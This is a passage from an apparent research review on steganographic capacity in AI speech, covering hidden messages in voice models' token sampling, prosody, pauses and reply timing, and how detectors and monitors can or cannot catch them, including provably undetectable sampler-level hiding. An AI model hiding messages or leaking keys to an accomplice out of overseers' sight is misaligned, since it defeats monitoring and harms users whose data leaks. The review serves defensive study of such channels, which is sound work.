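Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets*, measured the right quantity, the entropy at each step given the text and the earlier tokens. They studied CosyVoice 2, an openly available text-to-speech model, but reported only relative changes. To stop the model from skipping, repeating or mispronouncing words, they trained it to concentrate probability on sequences that were already likely. Training on English reduced its entropy on an English test set to 54% of the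 original value. With sampling from the full distribution, the word error rate fell from 7.10% to 2.13%. In Chinese, entropy fell to 42% of the original value, and errors also became rarer.

So developers have a commercial reason to train models that leave less room for hidden messages. If the same reductions applied to the example above, 200 bits per second would become 84 to 108. Sampler settings also limit capacity. By default, CosyVoice 2 normally picks from no more than the 25 most likely tokens, which caps the entropy of each choice at about 4.6 bits.

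There is also some indirect evidence that Moshi has a real choice of tokens. As a baseline for their own watermark, Lee and colleagues used an older one that makes a secret quarter of the possible tokens more likely. They applied it to the first four tokens in each frame and measured how far it moved Moshi's probabilities from their normal values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of this shift, was about 2.5 bits per frame. It would have been close to zero if one token had nearly all the probability at each step. This doesn't convert directly into entropy, but it makes a capacity near zero unlikely. All of this evidence is consistent with two bits per token, but also with half a bit or four bits, which would give 50 or 400 bits per second.

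### Reading the tokens back

These calculations assume that the receiver knows exactly which tokens the model produced. Someone who records a call has only the sound and must convert it back into tokens. As Lee and colleagues point out, this changes some tokens even when nobody has altered the audio, because the encoder often picks a similar-sounding token instead of the original.

A lossless recording still contains nearly all the original information in principle, but ordinary software won't recover all of it. A sender can add redundancy so that the message survives a few wrong tokens, but this lowers the rate. Timing errors are especially harmful. *MARC* (2026), which presents a watermark for generated audio, explains that one alignment error can spread to the bits that follow it. A detector that only has to decide whether a watermark is present is less sensitive to this problem because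 it can add up evidence from the whole recording.

Redundancy can greatly reduce how much information a hidden message carries. *STEAD* (2026) reports results for PSARS, an existing method that hides messages in text so that they survive some editing. PSARS hid 13.81 bits per 1,000 tokens in text with an entropy of 3.48 bits per token, so it used only 0.4% of the available entropy. At that efficiency, the 200 bits per second in the example would fall to 0.8, and sending a card number would take more than a minute. The 0.4% figure isn't a forecast for speech, because *STEAD*'s own method hid significantly more than PSARS and errors in text differ from errors in sound. But a capacity estimate that assumes perfect reception could be hundreds of times too high for a real call.

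### SparSamp with a speech model

Wang and colleagues also tested SparSamp on speech. They generated clips of about three seconds with WaveRNN, an older model that builds a waveform one sample at a time. The method hid 4.83 bits per token, or 96.5% of the entropy, so this limit is nearly achievable in audio as well as in text.

The paper's headline figure for this model, 9,223 bits per second, is the number of message bits the computer could embed per second of running time, not per second of speech. At 4.83 bits per token, that is about 1,900 tokens per second. If each token is one sample and the audio has 16,000 samples per second, generating one second of speech took more than eight seconds, which is too slow for a live call.

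On the same assumptions, each second of finished audio would hold about 77,000 hidden bits, or 70 times the ceiling for Moshi's codec. The figure is higher because WaveRNN draws every sample at random, so even the faint noise in its speech can hold a message. Moshi makes only 100 random choices per second, and its decoder computes the audio from them. An earlier experiment used WaveNet, which also generates one sample at a time, so similar randomness was available.

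A message hidden at this high rate is fragile. SparSamp preserves the model's output distribution, but the receiver needs the exact tokens to recover the message. In a model that generates audio sample by sample, that means having a perfect digital copy of the waveform.

### Hiding data in an existing recording

Other methods slightly alter existing speech. How much they can hide depends on how much change a listener would notice, how many errors the receiver can tolerate, and how easily a statistical test could detect the change. A speech model's entropy doesn't limit them, because they don't have to preserve the model's probabilities.

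The lowest rates come from speech that is already heavily compressed, which has little spare detail to alter. Yang and Peng (2018), in *A novel method of speech information hiding based on 3D-Magic Matrix*, hid 6 bits in every 30-millisecond frame of speech encoded with G.723.1, a telephone codec that uses 6,300 bits per second. That is 200 bits per second (the same as in the Moshi example, by coincidence), or about 3% of the compressed data. Across 2,000 samples of men and women speaking Chinese and English, a standard automatic measure of speech quality fell by no more than 4%.

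An uncompressed recording has room for far more hidden information. In *WavInWav*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to hide two seconds of speech inside another two seconds of speech. Listeners heard the original and altered versions of 20 clips and tried to tell which version a third clip matched. They were right in 50.75% of 400 attempts, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

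The hidden speech was much worse after recovery. On an automatic quality scale from −0.5 to 4.5, the altered recordings scored 4.00 at 16,000 samples per second, while the recovered speech scored only 1.61. At 24,000 samples per second, the recovered speech scored 1.70, and its voice was closer to the original speaker's. Fan and colleagues don't give a rate in bits, and their result can't easily be converted into one. Uncompressed speech at 16,000 samples per second takes 256,000 bits per second, but the network recovered only an approximation of it. A neural codec can describe recognisable speech in about 1,000 bits per second, so the useful information may be closer to that rate.

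Fan and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, overwriting half the bits in every sample with the secret recording. This has a nominal rate of 128,000 bits per second, but the resulting audio was so noisy that a listener would notice immediately. The number of bits that fit in a file is therefore a poor estimate of how many can stay hidden.

### Speech that contains a copy of itself

Hidden data can also protect a recording. *A Training-Free Proactive Defense Against Partial Speech Manipulation via Self-Embedding Steganography* (Özer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to hide a compressed copy of a recording inside the recording itself. If someone later replaces a word, the copy still contains the original word, and software can compare the copy with the altered recording.

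The researchers used recordings with 16,000 samples per second and changed at most the least significant bit of each sample, which gives 16,000 one-bit positions per second. The compressed copy needs about 980 bits per second. With a 64-bit marker to help the software find it, one copy for a one-second recording takes up 1,044 bits, so 15 copies fit. The software takes a majority vote across the copies for each bit. In every test it recovered the hidden data without error, even after the researchers had replaced words.

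To test the defense, Özer and colleagues replaced one or two words with words from other recordings of the same speaker. They set the detector's threshold so that false alarms and misses were equally common. The error rate was 9% to 10% for one replaced word and 4% to 5% for two. Three existing detectors, which analyzed the sound without any hidden data, had error rates of 44% to 50% for one word; guessing would give 50%. Very short replacements were harder to detect, and the self-embedding method's error rate was above 20% for those shorter than a tenth of a second.

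The experiment shows that a lossless recording can reliably hold nearly 1,000 useful bits per second, plus a great deal of redundancy. Someone with a worse motive could send a different message at the same rate. However, this way of hiding data is old and well known, and Wang and colleagues note that statistical tests detect it easily. A provider that had logged the audio tokens could also detect any later changes by decoding the tokens again and comparing the result with the audio it sent.

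### Watermarks

Watermarks use far less capacity. WavMark, a 2023 method, can hold up to 32 bits in one second of audio, which is enough for an identification number but slow for sending a document.

Some watermarks don't contain a message. Redwing, which Lee and colleagues developed, shows only whether speech came from a particular model. Even this needs enough audio, because the detector has to combine weak evidence from many frames. In audio that nobody had tampered with, almost all of the watermarks it missed were in answers of four seconds or less. *MARC* embeds a message of several bits and repeats it through the recording so that it can survive compression.

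A covert message could carry data faster than a watermark. Watermark designers choose a low rate because they expect strangers to copy, trim and compress the audio, but an accomplice who records a call directly may receive a much cleaner version.

### Putting the rates side by side

The table gives each rate per second of audio, with the conditions that it depends on.

| Method | Hidden bits per second of audio | Type of speech | What the receiver needs or gets |
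|---|---|---|---|
| Redwing watermark (Lee and colleagues) | One yes-or-no answer per recording | Generated, from Moshi and two text-to-speech models | Usually more than four seconds of audio |
| WavMark watermark | Up to 32 | Any recording | A short identifying message |
| Telephone speech (Yang and Peng) | 200 | Recorded, 8,000 samples per second, compressed to 6,300 bits per second | The exact compressed data |
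| Moshi example | 200 if each token has 2 bits of freedom; ceiling 1,100 | Generated, 100 tokens per second | The exact tokens |
| Self-embedding (Özer and colleagues) | About 980 useful bits, in 16,000 positions | Recorded, 16,000 samples per second, lossless | Exact recovery in all tests |
| SparSamp with WaveRNN (Wang and colleagues) | About 77,000, if each token is one of 16,000 samples per second | Generated, lossless | The exact samples |
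| WavInWav (Fan and colleagues) | One second of speech; no rate in bits | Recorded, 16,000 or 24,000 samples per second | An approximate copy of the hidden speech |

These figures can't be ranked against each other because the conditions are too different. For example, a method that hides something in every sample can hide less per second of audio when the sample rate is lower. At the 8,000 samples per second of an ordinary phone line, self-embedding would have half as many positions, so only seven copies would fit instead of 15.

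Most of the high rates also depend on a lossless file, and many calls don't provide one. Compression discards the kind of detail these methods use. Fan and colleagues found that converting the recording to MP3 made the hidden speech less accurate, even without the obvious damage of their noisy baseline.

A listener can understand speech with a lot of noise in it, so the approximate recovery in WavInWav may be good enough for a spoken message, but a password is useless if one character is wrong. A fair comparison would count only the bits recovered correctly after error correction, but these papers report different measures of success.

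The studies also measure secrecy in different ways. Yang and Peng used an automatic quality score. Fan and colleagues used human listeners, and acknowledge that they didn't test their method against steganalysis. SparSamp's claim to secrecy is mathematical and applies to software as well as to human listeners. A method that can hide 1,000 bits per second from human listeners may be able to hide almost nothing from a statistical detector.

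## How much could pitch, emphasis and pauses carry?

A speaker changes pitch and pace only a few times a second, while a recording contains thousands of samples a second. Pitch, emphasis and pauses can therefore carry much less hidden information than fine spectral detail. However, information hidden this way is harder to remove, because listeners notice when a voice loses its normal rise and fall, and even a poor phone line preserves most of that pattern.

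In a model like Moshi, the audio tokens determine the pitch and pauses as well as the texture of the sound, so a message in the prosody uses part of their capacity rather than adding to it. A separate estimate for prosody is useful because it shows how much information could still get through if the fine detail of the sound were lost.

### Measuring prosody

Researchers usually start with a recording and its transcript. A program called a forced aligner matches the two and marks when each word begins and ends. Other software then measures the sound:

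- Pitch is the fundamental frequency of the voice, which in a person is how many times per second the vocal folds open and close. The pitch contour is its rise and fall over a word or phrase.
- Loudness is the energy of the sound, usually averaged over a word.
- Speaking rate is the number of syllables per second. For a single word, researchers divide its duration by its number of syllables.
- Pause length is the gap between the end of one word and the start of the next.
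- Response delay is the gap between the end of the caller's speech and the start of the reply, so measuring it requires a recording of both sides.

The first four measurements come from *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context* (Regev, Ohams and colleagues, 2025), which analysed English audiobooks. The researchers expressed pitch relative to each narrator's own range, since a high pitch for one person may be low for another. They estimated how strongly a narrator emphasised each word from a combined measure of pitch, loudness and duration. No pause followed 89.4% of the words, which leaves about 16 pauses a minute at 150 words per minute.

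These features tend to change together. Raising the pitch usually takes more vocal effort, which makes the voice louder, and reaching a high pitch takes time, which lengthens the word. Synthetic voices have the same patterns because they are trained on recordings of people. A model that varied each feature independently could send more information but would probably sound strange.

### How much information the words carry

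For comparison, the words in speech carry roughly 39 bits per second, according to a 2019 estimate by Christophe Coupé and colleagues. They used recordings of 17 languages, with ten native speakers per language reading 15 short texts. As CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates* (2019) explains, they multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in each syllable. A syllable counts for less if it is easy to predict from the one before. The average ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but people speak faster in languages with less information per syllable, such as Spanish, so all 17 languages had similar rates.

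The estimate falls when the prediction uses more context. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (Kamper, 2026) used language models that predict each word from all the words before it. For English audiobooks, a small model gave 28 bits per second and a much larger one, trained on far more text, gave about 25. The larger model predicted the words better, so specifying them took fewer bits.

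These figures leave out almost everything that a transcript omits. Either method would give the same information rate if someone read the English text in a monotone at the same speed.

### How much prosody the words predict

Much of a speaker's prosody follows from the words. In American English, for example, pitch typically rises at the end of a yes-or-no question, and speakers tend to pause between sentences. As with audio tokens, only the variation in prosody that the words and context don't determine can carry a hidden message.

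In *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) measured this overlap using 585 hours of audiobooks. They trained language models to predict each word's prosody from the text, and calculated how much the text reduced the uncertainty. Converted into bits, the reduction was 1.06 for duration, 1.01 for emphasis, 0.90 for pauses and 0.43 for loudness. Each bit halves the range of likely values, so the text narrowed the range for a word's duration by about half, but for its loudness by only about a quarter.

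The estimate for pitch contours is much too high. It implies that a word's identity alone gives about 13 bits of information about its pitch contour, but an English word has only about 10 to 12 bits of entropy based on frequency, and it can't give more information than that. The likely cause is that each contour was represented by eight numbers, whose joint distribution is hard to estimate. Words do help predict pitch, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

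It also doesn't establish how many bits remain free. Duration and pitch are continuous, so the number of bits depends on how finely the sender can control them and the receiver can measure them. A pause that can last either 200 or 400 milliseconds carries at most one bit, while a pause that can take any of eight lengths in that range carries up to three. To estimate capacity, we have to determine how many different versions the sender can produce and the receiver can tell apart.

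Most of the context that helps predict prosody comes from nearby words. Regev and colleagues found that predictions of pitch, loudness and emphasis stopped improving after three to eight earlier words, depending on the feature, and after only one to three later words. They also point out that audiobooks may exaggerate the overlap between prosody and text, because books are written to make sense without sound. Prosody may therefore vary more independently of the words in spontaneous conversation.

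A different way to study this is to ask what prosody tells a listener that the words don't. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, trained some classifiers on the text of single sentences and others on the audio. They then compared how much each reduced the uncertainty about the speaker's meaning. The audio added:

- 0.20 bits per sentence about whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic
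- 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions a podcast speaker was expressing
- 0.38 bits about whether a sentence was a question, after the researchers had removed the punctuation

For sarcasm and emotion, the audio conveyed more than ten times as much information as the text, but the amounts were still small. At ten sentences per minute, emotion would convey about 5 bits a minute. This estimate is based on what classifiers could extract from ordinary expressive speech. Accomplices who agreed on a code could convey more, because they could use distinctions that mean nothing to anyone else.

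### A code at phrase boundaries

Suppose a voice agent can end each phrase with one of four pitch contours (a fall, a rise, a fall followed by a rise, or a level pitch) and then pause for one of three lengths. If all 12 combinations are equally likely, each phrase boundary carries log2(12), or about 3.6 bits. At 20 boundaries a minute, that is about 72 bits per minute, or 1.2 bits per second.

At this rate, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take about 107 seconds. A key is a realistic target for a slow channel because it can unlock a file of any size, if the accomplice already has the encrypted version. As plain text, 72 bits is nine characters. The example based on Moshi's audio tokens had a capacity of 200 bits per second, about 170 times as much.

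Natural speech would allow less. Most statements end with a falling pitch, for instance, so a voice that used all four contours equally often would sound odd. Suppose, purely for illustration, that once the words are known, the four contours have probabilities of 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, and the three pauses have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The entropy then falls to 2.5 bits per boundary, and it would fall further if the choice of pause depended on the contour.

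Errors also reduce the rate. If the 12 combinations are equally likely but the receiver misreads one in five as a random other combination, the capacity drops from 3.6 to 2.2 bits per boundary. The sender would have to use the rest for error correction.

The example could also underestimate the number of opportunities. Regev and colleagues cite research that found people speak in intonation units, short groups of words with their own pitch contour, at about one per second. Many of these units run into the next without a pause. If a model could choose a contour 60 times a minute but a pause length only 20 times, the total would be about 152 bits per minute.

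| Assumptions | Bits per minute | Time to send a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| 20 boundaries, 12 equally likely combinations | 72 | 107 seconds |
| The same, with the uneven probabilities above | 50 | 155 seconds |
| 12 equally likely combinations, one in five misread | 43 | 177 seconds |
| 60 contours and 20 pauses, all options equally likely | 152 | 51 seconds |

All of these rates are low compared with the 25 to 39 bits per second that the words carry, but high enough to leak a short secret during an ordinary phone call.

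### Experiments with pitch and syllable length

Researchers have been hiding data in prosody for more than 20 years, mainly to watermark recordings. In *Pitch and duration modification for speech watermarking*, Çelik, Sharma and Tekalp (2005) made small changes to the pitch and duration of voiced sounds, which are made with vibrating vocal folds. People vary these features naturally, so listeners didn't notice the changes. The watermark also survived compression by speech codecs that use only 5,000 to 8,000 bits per second, because these codecs have to preserve pitch and timing.

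*Watermark Synchronization for Feature-Based Embedding* (Coumou and Sharma, 2006) reports a pitch-based method that put about 8 bits into each second of speech. The receiver often detected different start and end points for the voiced sounds than the sender had. One extra or missing segment shifted every bit after it. Without a correction for this, 313 to 464 of about 1,000 bits were wrong, depending on the codec.

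They solved the problem with a code that could correct missing and extra bits, but it required sending ten bits for every bit of the message. It recovered the message without errors in all three of their tests, which covered uncompressed speech and two mobile phone codecs. The extra bits reduced the useful rate to about 0.8 bits per second, or 48 per minute, which is close to the phrase-boundary example with uneven probabilities. At that rate, a 128-bit key would take 160 seconds to send.

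Coumou and Sharma couldn't hear the changes in limited testing, but they didn't test whether software could detect them. Statistical tests may have a better chance than listeners. *Efficient Streaming Voice Steganalysis in Challenging Detection Scenarios* (2024) treats hiding data in the pitch values of internet call codecs as one of the main types of method a detector should look for.

A speech model can also control timing while it generates the audio. *DuraMark* (Mou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for a Mandarin text-to-speech model that stores one bit in the length of each syllable. If a syllable's length doesn't match its bit, the model shortens or lengthens the syllable by one frame, a few hundredths of a second. Eleven native speakers rated the naturalness of 20 sentences at 4.04 out of 5 with the watermark and 4.05 without it.

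Using a transcript from a speech recogniser, the detector found the watermark in 98.7% of marked recordings of 33 to 64 syllables, with false alarms in 1% of unmarked recordings. For recordings of 17 to 32 syllables, the detection rate was 94.2%. The watermark also survived neural codecs that almost completely removed three older watermarks, because these codecs rebuild the waveform but keep the length of each syllable.

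Mandarin speech has about five syllables per second, so this method inserts about 5 bits per second, four times the rate in the phrase-boundary example. But the detector only had to decide whether a known sequence of bits was there, which it could do even if it misread many of the syllables. Mou and colleagues don't report how many individual bits the detector read correctly, so the rate for a message the receiver doesn't already know could be much lower. They also didn't test whether someone without the sequence could tell that the speech had a watermark.

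The experiment also shows that precise control over timing requires special training. The researchers trained the part of the model that produces the sound to follow the requested durations closely. Without this training objective, the detection rate fell from 98.7% to 34.2%. When they kept the objective but didn't give that part the durations as an input, the rate was 47.3%. An ordinary text-to-speech model may therefore be unable to send a message through such small differences in timing, although it could still use longer and shorter pauses.

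Commercial voice models offer coarser control. GPT-Live-1, for example, accepts written instructions about tone and pace, which could be enough for a code with two or three speaking styles. Accidental changes in the voice would add errors to any such code.

### Who could read the message?

A code also needs a receiver that can tell the versions apart. A human accomplice with a recording can use ordinary software to measure pitch and pauses much more precisely than by ear. The task is harder for another AI model that has to rely on what it perceives directly.

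GPT-4o would have been a poor receiver of hidden messages in the emotion test by He and colleagues, because it strongly favoured the answer "happy". If a sender used the two emotions equally often, GPT-4o's answers would convey about 0.09 bits for each clip it labelled. Even with perfect error correction, sending a 128-bit key would take about 1,400 sentences, or more than two hours at ten sentences per minute.

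This probably underestimates what current models can do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody had trained it to receive such a code. Ivry and Watanabe cite a 2025 study by Chiang and colleagues in which audio-language models judging speaking style agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. But in Ivry and Watanabe's own tests, the benefit of audio varied greatly between models. A code that works between two copies of one model might fail with a different receiver.

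A model that agrees with people about speaking style also may not be able to detect a syllable that is one frame too long. Mou and colleagues read their watermark with a separate network trained to measure durations. Two models without such a tool would probably have to use larger differences, which a monitor could also measure more easily.

### Response delays in full-duplex models

An intruder on the server can hide a message in the length of the delay before a reply by holding back the audio. In older voice systems, the model itself normally couldn't do this, because the turn detector and computing time set the delay.

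A full-duplex model can vary when it starts speaking. Moshi, for example, works in 80-millisecond frames and can start a reply in any of them. If eight starting times would all seem normal, the choice among them could carry up to 3 bits. At six replies a minute, that is up to 18 bits per minute, enough to send a 128-bit key in about seven minutes. The model could also hide information in whether and when it interrupts or murmurs something like "mm hmm".

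The real capacity is probably lower. The range of natural delays may be narrow, because a reply that starts too early interrupts the caller and a long delay is annoying. The receiver also has to work out exactly when the caller stopped talking, which is hard if the last word trails off. If the receiver records the call at the caller's end, network delays and adjustments to playback speed add more errors. Releasing replies at a fixed pace would remove much of the channel but make the conversation feel less natural.

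Delays can also reveal information by accident. A longer silence from GPT-Live may mean that it has passed a question to a separate model, so a caller could learn something about how the system classified the question even if the wording of the answer didn't show it.

In some systems, an eavesdropper may be able to detect silences without hearing the call. *Understanding Information Hiding in iOS* (2014) describes an attack in which malicious software on an iPhone sent Siri a pattern of speech and silence. The connection was encrypted, but speech produced larger packets than silence did, so someone watching the network could read the pattern. The reported rate was about 4 bits per second, which is hard to reconcile with the shortest periods that worked, one second of speech and two seconds of silence. The attack used audio going to the assistant, but the assistant's replies could reveal their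 pauses in the same way if the codec sends less data during silence.

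## How well can hidden messages in speech be detected?

An overseer can stop a hidden message without reading it if a detector can tell altered clips from clean ones. A false alarm is a clean clip that the detector flags, and a miss is an altered clip that it lets through. The detection error is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A detector that guesses at random has an error of 50%, as does one that flags every clip or none.

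In published tests, error rates range from almost zero to 50%. Detectors do well on messages inserted into a recording by a method that the detector's builders know. They do much worse with unfamiliar methods, and a message hidden in a speech model's random draws can be impossible to find from the audio alone.

### How a detector works

Researchers train a detector on matched clips with and without a hidden message. They reduce each clip to a set of measurements, called features, and a classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart from these features. Then they test the detector on clips that weren't used in training.

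Much of the work in detecting hidden messages is choosing which features of the audio to measure. Ghasemzadeh and Kayvanrad (2017), in *Comprehensive Review of Audio Steganalysis Methods*, describe about 15 years of attempts. One of the simplest features is the ratio of ones to zeros among the last bits of the samples. Others use the close relationship between neighboring samples in natural sound, which lets a program predict each sample fairly well from the few before it. A hidden message adds a little noise, which makes the predictions slightly worse.

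Some early detectors used features designed for speech recognition. Those features imitate human hearing, with fine resolution at low frequencies and coarse resolution at high ones. This is a poor choice for steganalysis, because people who design hiding methods put the changes where the ear won't notice them. Detectors improved when researchers reversed the scale so that high frequencies had the finest resolution.

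The ideal test would compare a clip with its clean original, which an overseer doesn't have. *Calibrated Audio Steganalysis* (2017) describes a substitute, which is to hide a new message in the clip and measure how much the clip's features change. They change a lot if the clip was clean, but only a little if it already contained a message.

The researchers tested the detector on 4,169 ten-second clips of speech and music and the same number of altered clips. At the lowest rate, the message took up 0.78% of the file, or about 5,500 bits per second. The detector was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 89.9% for an earlier detector that used similar features without the second message. But the researchers chose the program that inserted the second message to match the one that had inserted the first. An overseer would have to know or guess which program had inserted the first message.

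Newer detectors use neural networks, which learn their own features from the training clips. They are often more accurate, but it can be hard to find out what they have learned.

### Messages in compressed phone calls

*Hierarchical Graph Neural Network for Compressed Speech Steganalysis* (Hemis, Kheddar and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for calls that use G.729A, a codec for internet telephony. G.729A cuts speech into short frames and describes the spectrum of each one with a few codewords from a fixed table. The detector was tested on messages hidden by influencing which codewords the encoder picks. To hide messages this way in a voice service, someone would have to tamper with the codec, because the speech model only supplies the codec's input audio.

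Each altered codeword looks normal on its own. But the spectrum of natural speech changes smoothly from frame to frame, and the hidden bits disturb this pattern. The detector therefore treats a clip as a graph, a set of points with links between them, in which each point is a frame and the links join neighboring frames. It works as follows:

1. The first layer of the network combines the codewords of each frame with information from its neighbors.
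2. Two further layers repeat this, so that information from frames further away also comes in.
3. The network averages the results of each layer over the whole clip and adds the averages together.
4. A classifier uses the total to label the clip as clean or altered.

The researchers used 113 hours of English and Chinese speech. They varied the clip length from 0.5 to 10 seconds. They also varied how much of the available hiding capacity the message used (the embedding rate), from 20% to 100%. Half of the test clips contained a message. The table gives the percentage of clips that the detector labelled correctly.

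| Clip length | 20% embedding | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 70.20 | 83.35 | 92.58 | 95.63 | 98.26 |
| 5 seconds | 90.76 | 98.88 | 99.89 | 99.97 | 99.98 |
| 10 seconds | 95.17 | 99.68 | 99.94 | 100 | 100 |

At full embedding, half a second of speech is enough for a detection error below 2%. At 20% embedding, the error is about 30% on half-second clips but drops to about 5% on ten-second clips. A sender can make detection harder by hiding less in each second, but then needs a longer call to send the same message, which gives the detector more audio. Hemis and colleagues acknowledge that their detector performs poorly at rates below 20%.

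Detectors for this hiding method have improved a lot. On ten-second clips with an embedding rate of 20%, a 2012 detector with hand-made features was right 64.50% of the time, and a 2019 neural network was right 92.38% of the time. On half-second clips at the same rate, the 2019 network was right 71.78% of the time, slightly better than a newer detector. The newer detector takes 0.045 seconds to check ten seconds of speech on an ordinary processor, so it could run during live calls.

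Small changes to the detector's design had large effects. Averaging only the last layer of the network instead of all three reduced accuracy on ten-second clips at 20% embedding from 95.17% to 52.56%. This version could hardly find the hidden messages, though they were just as detectable as before. One detector's failure to find a message is therefore weak evidence that the message can't be found.

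### Methods missing from the training data

A company that monitors its voice agents usually won't know which hiding method to expect. Hemis and colleagues warn that their detector is of limited use for other codecs and other ways of hiding data in calls, including methods that alter how the codec encodes pitch. They also didn't test it on live calls, which have background noise and network faults.

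Researchers build targeted detectors for one known hiding method, and universal detectors that are meant to work for any. In their review, Ghasemzadeh and Kayvanrad compared five detectors in both roles, using four hiding methods at various rates. In the universal test, the best detector was right about 99% of the time. The weakest was right for 83.8% of clips with simple sound but only 50.4% of those with complex sound, in which the samples change rapidly and can mask a message. These results probably overstate how well the detectors would handle a new hiding method, since the training clips seem to have included all four methods used in the test.

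Results from images suggest how much harder detection becomes when the test data differ from the training data. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) reports that leading detectors did no better than guessing when the test images came from a different collection than the training images. The paper's own detector was right at least 76.55% of the time when the hiding method used a different kind of neural network from the one in training. Detection may be easier or harder in speech than in images, but detectors for voice services will also meet unfamiliar data, because developers keep adding voices and languages and replacing the models.

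In *Evaluating Multimodal Steganalysis for Split-Payload Audiovisual Steganography*, Paudel, Jha and Parakh (2026) hid messages in video of people speaking, splitting each message between the sound and the picture. The sound carried 0.08 bits per sample, which would be 1,280 bits per second at 16,000 samples per second. An audio-only detector and a video-only detector were each right exactly 50% of the time. A detector that combined the two appeared to succeed, with an accuracy of 93.62%.

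The researchers then replaced the audio with silence, and the combined detector was still right 93.50% of the time. When they blanked out the video instead, it was right only 50% of the time. It had therefore learned nothing useful from the sound, and the experiment provides no evidence that it could find a message in speech. All 153 of the altered clips it missed were of the same actor, one of only three in the test set. Paudel and colleagues suspect that it relied on the actors' appearance instead of the hidden data, though appearance can't be the whole explanation if each actor was in both clean and altered clips.

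It also provides little evidence that the message was undetectable. A score of exactly 50.00% in every test suggests that the audio-only detector gave nearly the same answer for every clip, as a network may do when its training fails. The detector in *Calibrated Audio Steganalysis* was almost always right when messages were hidden at a similar rate, 0.125 bits per sample. But it was detecting a simpler hiding method, while the method in the 2026 experiment concentrates the changes in loud parts of the speech.

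Nearly all of this research uses recordings of people. A detector trained on these recordings might flag an AI voice merely because it is synthetic. To avoid this, developers would need clips from the model they are monitoring that contain no hidden messages, and would probably have to collect new ones whenever the model changed.

### Relative entropy

Better training and more data can't help if there is nothing to find. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated detection as a choice between two explanations for the same audio. Either it came from the ordinary distribution, C, or from the distribution of message-bearing output, S. He measured the difference between them by their relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

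D(C‖S) = the sum over all possible outputs x of C(x) × log2(C(x) / S(x))

Here C(x) is the probability that ordinary output is x, and S(x) is the probability that output carrying a message is x. The relative entropy is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model normally chooses between two pauses with equal probability, but hiding a message changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%. The relative entropy is then 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log2(0.5/0.4), or about 0.03 bits per pause.

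If clips with hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as ordinary clips, no detector can beat guessing. A detector that flags 30% of ordinary clips will also flag 30% of clips with messages and miss the other 70%, so its two error rates average 50%. One that flags 1% of ordinary clips will miss 99% of clips with messages, which also averages 50%. A larger neural network or better features would not help, because any calculation on the audio gives the same distribution of results for both kinds of clip.

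Cachin also showed that when the relative entropy, D, is above zero, a detector that never raises a false alarm has a miss rate of at least 2 to the power of −D. Such a detector must miss at least 93% of the messages when D is 0.1 bits, 50% when it is one bit, and 0.1% when it is ten bits. Those limits apply to the best possible detector, and a real one may do much worse.

Evidence of hidden messages accumulates over repeated calls. If the calls are independent and each has 0.1 bits of relative entropy, 100 calls have a total of 10 bits, so a sender who would almost certainly go undetected in one call may be detected over 100.

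How well a message is hidden depends partly on what counts as ordinary communication. Cachin points out that an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Similarly, a message in synthetic speech is well hidden only where people expect synthetic speech. A computer-generated voice on the phone would have attracted attention by itself twenty years ago, but it wouldn't now that many businesses answer the phone with AI.

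### The WaveNet experiment

Steganographers once considered zero relative entropy mostly theoretical, because nobody can write down the exact probability of a photograph or a recorded sentence. A generative model solves this problem by calculating the probabilities itself. *When Provably Secure Steganography Meets Generative Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on speech.

Sampler-level hiding uses an encrypted message in place of the random numbers that a speech model normally needs. Someone with the key and the same model can recover the message from the audio.

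The researchers gave a text-to-speech system 1,000 short sentences, and WaveNet produced the sound sample by sample, at 16,000 samples per second. They saved the clips, which were 0.5 to 3 seconds long, in an uncompressed format. They hid messages at rates of 0.1 to 0.5 bits per sample, or 1,600 to 8,000 bits per second.

For comparison, they also hid messages at the same rates with two conventional methods. The simpler one raises or lowers samples by one unit so that their last bits match the message. The other concentrates its changes where ordinary audio compression would have altered the sound anyway.

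They tested each method with two established sets of audio features and trained a separate detector for each method and message size. Half of the clips were for training and half for testing, and they averaged the results over ten random ways of dividing the clips. The detection error was:

- near 0% for the simple method at every rate
- close to 0% for the more careful method at the highest rates, and higher for shorter messages
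- near 50% for messages in WaveNet's random draws at every rate

The conventional methods are important to the experiment because they show that the detectors worked on synthetic speech. The detectors found messages that these methods added after generation, but not messages of the same size embedded during generation. The experiment is old but still useful evidence, because other detection tests on synthetic speech are rare.

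The study has several weaknesses. The clips were short, and the detectors had only 500 sentences to learn from. The detectors used features from research on altered recordings, and the study didn't test a neural network on the audio. It did test two neural networks on a similar method for images, with 10,000 clean and 10,000 altered pictures at each message size, and their error was still above 49%.

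The mathematical proof also doesn't rule out a much better detector than the ones in the experiment. It shows that the average relative entropy per sample is below 2/n, where n is the number of samples in the clip. This limit approaches zero as the clip gets longer, but the limit for the whole clip is two bits at any length. According to the formula for a detector with no false alarms, two bits of relative entropy would allow a miss rate as low as 25%.

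*STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026), which deals with text, explains that the coding technique in the WaveNet experiment is not provably secure because it reuses randomness from one token to the next. Three later methods, Meteor, iMEC and Discop, are provably secure, but software can still depart from the mathematics. Fleshman describes a test by Cao and colleagues that exploits rounding. Because computers store probabilities with limited precision, some hiding methods produce the least likely tokens less often than they should.

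### Conditions for an undetectable message

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which an overseer may be able to break:

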